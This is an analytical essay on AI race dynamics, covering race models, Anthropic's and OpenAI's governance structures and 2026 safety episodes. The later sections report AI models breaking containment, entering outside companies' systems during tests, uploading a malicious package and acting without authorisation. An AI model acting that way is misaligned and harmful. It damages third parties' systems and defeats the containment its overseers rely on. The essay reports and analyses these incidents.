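The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose that pace. With a much shorter dangerous period, or a much lower risk at full speed, no strength of competition would make them choose that pace. The results about incentives are more robust. Each extra laboratory makes the others less willing to accept a delay, and if every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the common pace because nobody could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete.

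### A leader that can wait for safety research

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can race, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, below the firms' top speed. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of that research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. The follower can therefore race without adding to the danger until it catches up.

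In the "pacing equilibrium", the follower always races, but the leader may pause. If the leader isn't too far ahead of safety research, it stops until the research and the follower catch up, and then both firms advance no faster than the research. If the leader is too far ahead of the research, it would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing. The follower therefore moves faster than the leader, but only the leader's choice affects the current danger.

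Two firms that start level with safety research can keep to its pace only if the hazard of disaster is high enough. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, *α* the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot keep to that pace, because either would gain by racing. If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, unconditional racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. Between these values, the firms may either race or keep pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the two values are 0.5 and 1.

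In one example with a mid-range hazard, a leader faces a rival that will race whatever happens. The leader's expected payoff is 0.3448 if it races at once and 0.3396 if it waits for the rival to catch up before racing. The difference is only about 1.5 percent, but a leader that cares only about profit will race at once.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm can hide its progress for six months, until it deploys the model, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. A firm that races in secret then gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. In the middle range of hazards, pacing breaks down if the delay is long enough. Internal use of unreleased models therefore matters even if those models never harm anyone directly. Information reduces the danger in this model because it lets a firm respond to cheating. It increases the danger in the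 older model by Armstrong and colleagues, where firms mainly use it to learn how close their rivals are.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. But AI developers carry out much of this research themselves, so a leader that stopped work on capabilities could speed up safety research, and a follower that spent everything on catching up could slow it down.

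### What a firm keeps if it loses

Size has no direct role in any of these results, but it can affect how much a firm would keep if it lost the race. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same *e*, but their derivation for two teams uses only the follower's *e*. Suppose Google would keep 40 percent of the value of a safe outcome if Anthropic won, because of its cloud business and its stake in Anthropic, and Anthropic would keep 10 percent if Google won. Google's *e*, the share it would lose, is then 0.6, and Anthropic's is 0.9. With a lead of 0.45, Anthropic could set its safety as high as 0.75, but Google could go no higher than 0.5 with the same lead. The larger firm would take more risk as leader than the smaller one, because the firm chasing it would lose more by coming second.

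The comparison reverses if a rival's AI would destroy the incumbent's old business. If Google would keep only 5 percent after losing, its *e* would be 0.95, and Anthropic as leader could maintain safety of only about 0.47. An incumbent that fears replacement can therefore put as much pressure on the leader as a start-up with no other product. Premise 5 should be narrowed to claim that a firm raises the risk for others if it is close enough to win and would keep little if it lost. Some challengers fit that description, and an incumbent whose main product is about to become obsolete might too.

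## Company charters that let directors put safety before profit

A founder who expects a race to push her company into taking risks can try to bind it in advance by changing its legal form. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), and at both a body with a public mission chooses most or all of the directors. These two companies are also the leading challengers, the firms that premise 4 is about, so premise 1 is weakest for those firms if their charters work as intended.

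### What the directors of a benefit corporation may do

Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013. Under its statute, their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, lists its public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity in the long term.

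Directors of an ordinary company who delay a model to protect the public must believe that the delay will eventually benefit the company too. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can delay it even if they admit that the company will never benefit. The craigslist directors openly admitted that they did not want to maximise the company's value. In a PBC, that admission would not by itself have been a breach of duty.

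The public benefit corporation (PBC) form may matter most when a company is for sale. Suppose a careful buyer offers $80 a share in cash for an AI developer and a reckless one offers $100. Under the *Revlon* rule, an ordinary board that has decided to sell must accept the higher offer. Lawyers generally read the PBC statute as letting directors accept the lower one, because directors must balance the same interests in a sale as in any other decision. This reading is largely untested.

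However, the statute does not require directors to put safety first. It protects directors whose decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A judge would probably let a board withhold a model that would earn $10 billion, or release it over the objections of its own safety staff. Unless the charter says otherwise, a failure to balance the interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith, so directors with the usual charter protection would not owe damages for it.

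Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so people harmed by a PBC's product have no claim under this part of the law. The plaintiffs must together own 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, 2 percent of the company was worth about $19 billion. Since the November listing, $2 million has been enough, or roughly 24,000 shares at the listing price, which makes a suit much easier to bring. Most shareholders who can sue would gain from higher profits, but an investor with savings spread across the economy might still sue a reckless board, and would have a better argument than James McRitchie had against Meta.

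*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, notes that shareholders have brought very few such cases. Scholars doubt that the statute can hold directors accountable for abandoning the public, and some think it adds little, because the business judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary companies who consider the interests of people other than shareholders. A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the report.

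### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

The statute lets each company's charter set who chooses its directors, and Anthropic has split that power among several groups. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the company's five classes of shares with arrangements at other founder-controlled companies.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
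|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

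The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to have the right incentives when its decisions could have consequences far beyond the company.

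The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. The company must notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which examined the charter that applied before the listing. If the trustees thought a planned release was too dangerous, they could advise against it or replace directors with others who could overrule the chief executive.

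The founders' single Class F share settles most other shareholder votes, including the election of the remaining three directors. The founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company, but have about five times the votes that stake would normally carry. Selling more shares to the public does not dilute this power. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders, and only then does the public get a real say. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

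Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares. At the listing price, that would reduce a holding of about $20 billion to about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the founders' personal reasons to seek profit, though they may care just as much about how much money their favourite causes will receive.

### How others can overrule the trust

One of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. When the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". Anthropic has used the exemption to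 put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

This rule would matter if the trustees wanted to stop a release and all four of their directors refused to help. The trustees could replace three of them, but the fourth would stay if the committee objected and the employees sided with management. The new directors would then have three votes out of seven. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust more generally.

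The trust also lacked a board majority when Anthropic filed to go public, because it had left one of its four board seats empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Under the earlier charter, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

Some of the rules are hard to check. Well before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized the company for not publishing the terms on which shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. In early October 2026, loops found no such power in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which was still private.

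Some check on the trustees is reasonable, because they choose one another and answer to no voters. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue the trustees. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which serves an aim rather than particular people, and its lawyers say that the company and large, long-standing shareholders can enforce it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees whose caution costs them money, but would be unlikely to sue trustees who tolerate a profitable danger.

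### What Anthropic told investors about profit

Anthropic warned buyers that its structure was "novel", that directors would have to balance shareholders' financial interests against two other interests, and that Class A shareholders would generally be unable to change the outcome of any vote. An investor who bought shares after these warnings cannot easily complain that the board gave up some profit for safety.

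The filing is less clear about how much profit the company would give up. Mowshowitz's analysis has a section headed "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits", but he thinks the company played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as normal as possible. He also reports that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Investors therefore learned that the company might forgo profit for safety, and that its business depends on what may be the most dangerous use of its models.

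In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because of the company's public benefit mission. On 19 November the shares opened 34 percent above the listing price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). By the next day the company and its existing holders had sold 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at that price (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers may have accepted that the mission could cost them money, or decided that it would never cost them much.

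### OpenAI's promises to donors and investors

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, and paid for its research with donations. When the research became too expensive for donations to cover, they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control in 2019. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

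A cap of this kind makes long shots less attractive. Suppose one plan would certainly return 5 times an investor's money and another has a 1 percent chance of returning 1,000 times. Without the cap, the second plan returns 10 times the investment on average, so an investor who cares only about the average prefers it. If returns are capped at 100 times the investment, the second plan returns only 1 times the investment on average, and the same investor prefers the first.

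OpenAI also told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". It warned that it might never make a profit, and that it was "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Investors put in billions of dollars despite such plain notice that the company might not maximise returns.

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this, and investors had no vote, but it could not uphold the dismissal after nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Fortune (2026) attributes the dismissal partly to reported safety concerns, whereas an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust.

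In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a PBC in which the nonprofit would hold a stake but no longer have control. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge. The conversion took effect in October 2025 and replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the company and can appoint and remove every director.

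The attorneys general also set conditions on how directors treat safety. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, announced that on safety and security issues directors must "consider only the mission" and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This is stricter than the balance the PBC statute requires. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, does not sit on the company's board. The foundation had a year to add at least one more director who was not on the company's board, and in September 2026 it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

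Profit can still influence safety decisions. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director who believes that OpenAI is more careful than its rivals could sincerely argue that the mission requires a fast release. By default the chief executive decides whether a model is safe enough, and the committee has to step in to stop him. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a law professor who specialises in nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

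If newer investors have not diluted the foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI, it is worth about $325 billion at the company's November 2026 valuation. A delay that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the foundation more than $30 billion that it could otherwise spend on good causes. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, owns nothing that would lose value in a delay.

### Musk's lawsuit and the postponed listing

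Usually only a nonprofit's directors or a state attorney general can sue to enforce its purpose. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit's mission by making money from the technology with Microsoft. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its original promises, and the attorneys general remain best placed to enforce the new ones.

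OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. In September, Altman told Fortune that the company would not list that year. "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public," he said, "given everything happening with safety" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He wanted to work on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could cooperate, while the company was still private (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

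Staying private spares OpenAI from being judged by stock market investors every quarter, and Altman may well have meant what he said. But OpenAI gave up little by delaying a listing while private investors were still willing to put in money, as they did in November. Dario Amodei called for slower AI development the same weekend, and Anthropic listed two months later. A listed company can spend the money it raises on safety research or on faster development, so neither company's decision about listing is good evidence of which will be more careful.

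### Founders with votes but no public benefit

Meta and Alphabet are ordinary corporations controlled by their founders, and neither has a trust or foundation that could stop the founders from releasing a dangerous model. Google's 2004 prospectus featured the motto "Don't be evil", but the motto had no legal force. Anthropic's founders similarly control general shareholder votes, but they do not choose most of the board.

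A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has a similar law. xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, months after Musk first sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission. The public did not find out until CNBC reported the change in August 2025. A founder who controls a company can easily withdraw this kind of commitment.

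In Delaware, a public benefit corporation can become an ordinary company if its board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the votes approve, unless its charter requires more. Anthropic's founders could supply that majority alone. The trust's directors would be the main obstacle, and Stokel-Walker reports that changes to the structure need substantial agreement among several parties.

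### Whether staff and suppliers hold the real power

The economists Hart and Zingales call the gradual loss of a company's social aims "amoral drift". They blame it on the unscrupulous takeovers described earlier and on directors' mistaken belief that the law requires them to maximise profit. Votes for founders and seats for trustees are designed to prevent this drift. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have protected themselves against the wrong people.

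It warns about "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a large share of future profits and whom the company cannot do without. An engineer on a fixed salary wants a stable employer, but one who holds shares gains if a risky project succeeds. An OpenAI employee's shares worth $1 million when investors valued the company at $29 billion would have sold for about $2.8 million in the sale that closed in early 2024, at a valuation of about $80 billion. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors considered treating the company's shares as worthless. Employees could prevent that loss by threatening to leave, an option that shareholders with no special skills did not have.

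Microsoft had similar power over OpenAI because it supplied the computers. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without Microsoft's servers. A supplier keeps this power even when a company takes away its votes, as Anthropic has done with Amazon and Google. Anthropic's employees, many of whom own valuable shares, may decide who fills the designated seat on its board.

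The chapter discusses paying staff partly according to safety. For example, a company could grant them more shares after three years without accidents. But somebody has to measure safety, and harm may appear long after the shares are granted. The company could instead take out loans that it need not repay if it keeps its promises, or loans that turn into shares if it breaks them, which would reduce the existing owners' stakes. Either kind of loan would make it expensive to abandon the mission. According to the chapter, start-ups probably could not find enough such lenders, since they cannot appeal to ordinary investors. Anthropic now can appeal to them, though people who bought its shares for a quick profit are unlikely to lend on these terms.

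The November 2023 crisis is not conclusive enough to support this argument. The chapter's account of what happened is explicitly speculative, and money is only one explanation for the revolt. Employees may have liked Altman, or distrusted a board that had given them almost no reasons. Scarce staff can also push a developer toward caution, because it might lose people it could not replace if it became plainly reckless. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic over the danger of AI, and calls to slow the race followed.

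Other critics think that mission-driven boards have too much power. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker that kept an independent board for its social mission after Unilever bought it. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories, and several American states then sold their pension funds' investments in Unilever. The board's members "could do whatever they wanted", one critic complained, and Unilever could not easily remove them. An AI company's board may need this kind of independence to hold back when investors are impatient, but it also makes the board's mistakes harder for others to correct.

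The charters' wording also gives directors a lot of discretion. Experts in the Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its own benefit to society. Kevin Frazier, a law researcher at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring that decisions on dangerous models go to the board, and called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

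A charter should specify who decides whether to release a dangerous model, even if its aims are broad. Anthropic could fairly defend broad aims on the grounds that nobody can write a useful definition of a dangerous model into a charter that has to last for decades. But a charter could still require the board to vote before the release of any model that passes a named danger threshold, and let the board revise the threshold as the technology changes. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit costs the company money.

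## What AI companies of different sizes did when caution was costly

By December 2026 several AI companies had faced a small version of the test Kreps described, in which caution costs money. The two companies that held back most publicly in 2026 were Anthropic and OpenAI. Both were challengers, although the argument predicts that challengers will rush and incumbents will hold back.

### Nine weeks without Mythos

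On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, but did not put it on general sale. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company warned that the model could enable cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and to some 40 others. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted the security argument in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

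Claude Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, without selling the model widely. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* adds that the company announced no plans for a commercial release. But nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released a version called Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to mythos.one, an unofficial guide, Fable 5 passes risky requests to an older model, while trusted partners can use Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards.

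Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the delay cost. The company's revenue averaged about $620 million a week in the first half of 2026, or $5.6 billion over nine weeks. If an immediate release would have raised revenue by 10%, Anthropic gave up roughly $560 million, minus whatever its partners paid. It also offered those partners $100 million of free use.

Restricting the model would have cost Anthropic almost nothing if it lacked the computers to serve everyone. Partners paid $25 for each million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced, five times the price of Anthropic's previous best model, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*. By September the public could use Fable 5.1 for $10 and $50 (mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*). A company that was short of computers, rather than cautious, would also start with a high price and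 few customers. The restriction also made the model harder to copy, and a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity for a company about to file for a stock-market listing, as Anthropic did eight weeks later.

Before the general release, Anthropic built a way to divert risky requests. This favors the security explanation over the others, because a shortage of computers would not have required it. None of these motives involves protecting an older business, and the restriction gave several incumbents, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, early access to a challenger's best model.

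### Two pauses at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability it classes as "Critical". A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

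On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company wrote that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20 percent.

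OpenAI had less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests, because its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, even one it doesn't plan to release. But the company could have interpreted that rule loosely, and it was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

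Astra reached customers soon after the August pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and by 11 September the company had launched GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand was so heavy. A company with such heavy demand loses less by pausing its training, because it may be able to use some of the same computers to serve customers. This might help explain the second pause, but the first came before the launch.

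The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), though a Reuters report dates the escape to 2 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, this time with no internet access during training. It also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

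On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", since it had become more persistent at its tasks and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day, and it could have presented a new model there. But its president was also due at a White House meeting about AI that day, so announcing the delay may have been politically useful.

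OpenAI had reason to fear lawsuits and new laws after telling a hundred organisations about its agents' trespassing. The pauses may therefore have been good for its shareholders as well as for the public. Investors do not seem to have minded, since they valued the company at $1.25 trillion in early November. Robert Armstrong predicted that investors would push out a chief executive who put safety first, but this has not happened to Sam Altman. However, the two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, too short to show what investors would do if OpenAI stopped for a year.

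### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic did not pause. In August it argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet on 30 July it had begun to disclose incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and by 9 September it had disclosed four. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but the tests were mistakenly left connected to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

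In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

The incumbents had the same problem. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. These incidents show that a company can harm outsiders with a model it has not released. An incumbent that keeps a model off the market but tests it carelessly is holding back in the sense of premise 3, yet it still puts the public at risk. The incident counts cannot be used to rank the firms by safety, because a company that tests more or investigates its records more thoroughly will find more incidents.

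### Releases that critics called hasty

Meta, an incumbent, moved quickly with AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Mark Zuckerberg had pressed his staff to loosen the bots' restrictions, telling them he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. In August Reuters obtained internal guidelines that allowed the bots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passage an error and removed it. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

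AI companions keep people on Meta's apps, where it sells advertising, so they add to its existing profit instead of displacing it. The replacement effect therefore gave Meta no reason to wait. If Zuckerberg made the remark about Snapchat, he was plainly describing pre-emption by a large incumbent.

xAI was a well-financed challenger when it released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on the social network X. It published no safety report with the model. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and an Anthropic researcher made a similar complaint. Both worked for competitors, but the missing report was easy to verify, and xAI published one about six weeks later.

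That winter, Grok let X users digitally undress real people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI announced a $20 billion funding round in the middle of the scandal, on 6 January 2026, and restricted the feature over the following days. The harm evidently did not deter its investors, as premise 4 implies. Musk has presented Grok as less censored than its rivals, so his convictions may have influenced the company as much as money did.

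DeepSeek released R1, with weights that anyone could download, in January 2025. Within two weeks, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 harmful requests on R1, and it complied with all of them. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model did almost as badly in the same test, complying with 96 percent of the requests, while OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 86 percent and its o1-preview with 26 percent. DeepSeek had no venture investors at the time because its founder's hedge fund paid for it. Pressure from investors who want huge wins, the cause given in Premise 4, therefore cannot explain this release.

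More careful firms have also cut corners. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before it published a model card. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers less than a week for safety checks on a major model, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

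Several developers have published policies that set out which safeguards a model needs before they train or release it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise*). But from 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

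On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is nearly the same as premise 5, except that the developers with the weakest protections need not be the smallest. Anthropic added that the situation it described had not yet arisen.

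The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and Anthropic will delay until its own are as good. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, and Anthropic could afford to do the same, it promises to make a serious effort to match it but does not commit to delay.

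These commitments don't cover a close rival with weak safeguards. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, the leader cuts its own safety the most in that situation. The second commitment is also fragile because it depends on every competitor. If Anthropic had five such competitors and each independently had a 10 percent chance of weakening its safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 41 percent.

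Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had turned against regulation, and a single company could not meet the strictest requirements. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that meeting its highest standard for protecting a model's weights from theft was "currently not possible". Anthropic also said that the existing safeguards had been affordable, but that those at higher levels might not be.

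The timing also fits a commercial motive. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its latest model could automate AI research at the level its policy treated as dangerous. Keeping the old promise was therefore about to become expensive. A promise that could halt training would also have looked awkward in the company's prospectus when it filed for a listing three months after the change.

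Critics disagreed about how much the change mattered. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", although he thought it better to break a promise openly in advance than silently before a release. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. It restricted Mythos six weeks after the rewrite, so dropping the promise did not end its caution, but customers and rivals can no longer count on it to pause.

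OpenAI's framework has had a similar clause since April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, "publicly acknowledge that we are making an adjustment", and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also "still keep safeguards at a level more protective" than the rival's. Because OpenAI must announce the adjustment, its use of the clause is easier to monitor than Anthropic's. The test of overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because once one dangerous system is available, a second may add little danger.

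Google DeepMind (2025) was less specific, saying that whether it adopted its own safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework has the same effect without mentioning rivals. It reserves its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model no longer meets that test once a competitor has released one like it. Incumbents and challengers therefore have much the same exception in their policies.

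### Safety grades and company size

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigned in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, grades developers twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of outside experts assessed nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The table gives overall grades from July 2026, with scores from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Values for the American firms are the November figures given earlier.

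| Rank | Company | Grade (score) | Value of the company or its owner | Older business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | About $1.5 trillion | None |
| 2 | OpenAI | C (2.28) | About $1.25 trillion | None |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | $3.25 trillion | Advertising |
| 4 | Meta | Above F | Below $1.86 trillion | Advertising |
| 5 or 6 | Alibaba Cloud | Above F | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Online retail |
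| 5 or 6 | Z.ai | Above F | Far less than the American firms above | None |
| 7 | xAI | F (0.65) | Above $1.86 trillion | Rockets and satellite internet |
| 8 | DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Private, with no market price | None; its founder's hedge fund finances it |
| 9 | Mistral | F | €11.7 billion in September 2025 | None |

Size does not predict the grades well. Of the three companies that failed, one is among the smallest in the table and another belongs to a company worth more than either Anthropic or OpenAI. In the previous edition, xAI ranked fourth of eight and Meta sixth (Fortune, 2025). xAI joined the much larger SpaceX in February 2026 and then fell to seventh, while Meta, still controlled by its founder, rose to fourth.

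The index mostly measures what companies write down and disclose. The experts rely on public documents and a questionnaire, which only five of the eight companies returned for the previous edition. A firm with a large policy staff can therefore score well without having safer models, and eWeek cautions that the scores do not certify how individual models behave. The institute also wants its grades to pressure companies, so it has little reason to be generous.

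Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The reviewers ranked Anthropic first even though it had abandoned its best-known promise in February.

### Which explanation fits best

Existing profits explain little of how these companies behaved. None of the incumbents seems to have been protecting an older product in these episodes, and Meta and Google each released something sooner than critics thought safe. The challengers behaved too differently from one another for premise 4 to describe them all. Anthropic and OpenAI delayed work that would have made them money, while xAI released first and added restrictions after a scandal.

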